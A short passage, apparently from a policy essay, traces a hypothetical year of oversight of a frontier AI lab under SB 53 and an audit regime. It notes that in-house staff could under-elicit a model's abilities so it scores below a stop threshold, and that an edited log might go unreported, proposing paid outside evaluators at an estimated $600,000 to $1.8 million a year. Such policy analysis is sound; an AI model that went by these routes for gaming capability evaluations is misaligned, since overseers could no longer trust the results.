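The agency would know about the run a month before it started and about the edited log within three days. Under SB 53 alone, the lab's own staff could have decided that the edited log wasn't serious enough to report. The public would have four short summaries and, by early December, a system card.

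The weakest point in this year is 29 July, because the lab's decision to stop depended on a test that its own staff ran. If they had tried only half-heartedly to bring out the model's abilities, it would have scored below the threshold and training would have continued. The auditor might have discovered this by repeating some of the tests in the autumn, but that would have been two or three months too late. The lab could instead pay an outside evaluator to run the tests at the end of pretraining and once or twice afterwards, which would remove its easiest way to cheat. At the prices Brundage and colleagues suggest for a short audit, these two or three rounds might cost between $600,000 and $1.8 million a year.
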